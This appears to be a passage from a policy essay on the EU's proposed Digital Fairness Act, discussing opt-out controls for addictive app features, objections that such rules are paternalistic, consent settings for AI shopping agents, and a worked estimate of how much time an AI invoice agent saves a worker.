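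Article 17 deals with autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits, and some interactions with AI. It mostly requires companies to let users turn these features off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected this, partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights organization, fears that companies will make the controls tiresome and people will blame the law, as with cookie banners. The proposal does ban some such tactics, including making it deliberately complicated to refuse and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision.

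The off switch is weaker than what the Commission suggested for Meta, which was to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default. This may be partly because the Meta case concerns a few very large platforms with particular risks, while the new law would also cover small firms. In the European Parliament, the Social Democrats want addictive features to start only after a user has explicitly agreed, and a Green negotiator called the opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

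The Commission estimates that the whole proposal could save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each EU resident. Even if all of that were time, valued at €15 an hour, it would come to only about two hours a year per person, so the estimate gives little reason to expect that the off switch will give many people much time back.

The proposal also covers AI agents that buy things. When someone first uses one, the business would have to ask whether she wants to confirm every contract, only certain types (such as those above a maximum price), or none beyond her initial selection. She could change her answer later (Jones Day, *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). This could spare her many approvals, but it doesn't settle whether the agent picks the best shop for her or the one that pays a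 commission.

The European Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal before it can become law, and as of late November 2026 they had no timetable. Goutbeek (2025) notes in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* that technology companies have already objected that existing law covers the harms.

### The charge of paternalism

TikTok argues that no single approach to screen time suits everyone. Adults are entitled to spend an evening watching clips, and many participants in the "Digital Addiction" experiment were content with how much they used their phones, so it is unclear why a regulator should decide for them.

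The charge hardly applies to an off switch, because users decide whether to use it. A default is less neutral, but some default has to exist, and companies currently choose it. Suppose 60% of users would rather have autoplay off, and only 10% of users ever change a setting. Half of all users then keep a feature they don't want if autoplay is on by default, while 30% go without a feature they would like if it is off. Going without autoplay is also less harmful than having it unwanted, because someone without it only has to press a button to see the next clip, while someone with it may lose half an hour of sleep.

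The real figures may differ. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. But people who answer such consultations are not typical users, and the figure excludes those who opposed action. Asking each user would avoid guessing, though being asked by every app would become a chore.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue instead in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive design undermines people's autonomy, so restricting it protects their choices. This is persuasive when a company ignores a user's request, such as by showing her more of the same after she presses "not interested". It is less persuasive for features that many people knowingly enjoy. A compulsory break at night would interrupt a nurse who gets home at two in the morning and wants to unwind, and she may have thought about how to spend that time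 more carefully than the regulator has. Rules that make adults' choices easier to state and harder for companies to override are therefore easier to defend than rules that set when adults can use a service.

### When saved time stays with the person

The amount the woman keeps from the invoice agent is

endorsed leisure gained = time saved × share that shortens her working day × share of that time she spends as she would endorse

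In the example, this is 256 × 0.12 × 0.5, or about 15 minutes. If she never watched an unwanted clip, she would gain 30 minutes. If half of the saved time shortened her working day and her evenings stayed the same, she would gain 64 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they show why the arrangement at work can matter more than the design of the feed.

She is most likely to keep the time if her contract or bargaining position lets her go home when the work is done, or if her firm agrees on shorter hours before it introduces the agent. The firm also has to avoid asking for more reports because they now take less work to produce, just as demand for more clean laundry used up the time that washing machines saved. And she has to be able to leave most of the agent's work unread, which depends on reliable tests or on checks by other software.

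When an AI assistant saves a person time at home, it helps if she decides in advance what the free time is for and uses a limit she can't dismiss with one tap. The assistant helps most if she pays for it herself, or if its provider's income doesn't depend on what it lets through to her. Thirty one-minute gaps add up to half an hour, but she can't use them to visit her brother. Even a free afternoon is of little use for that if he has to work.
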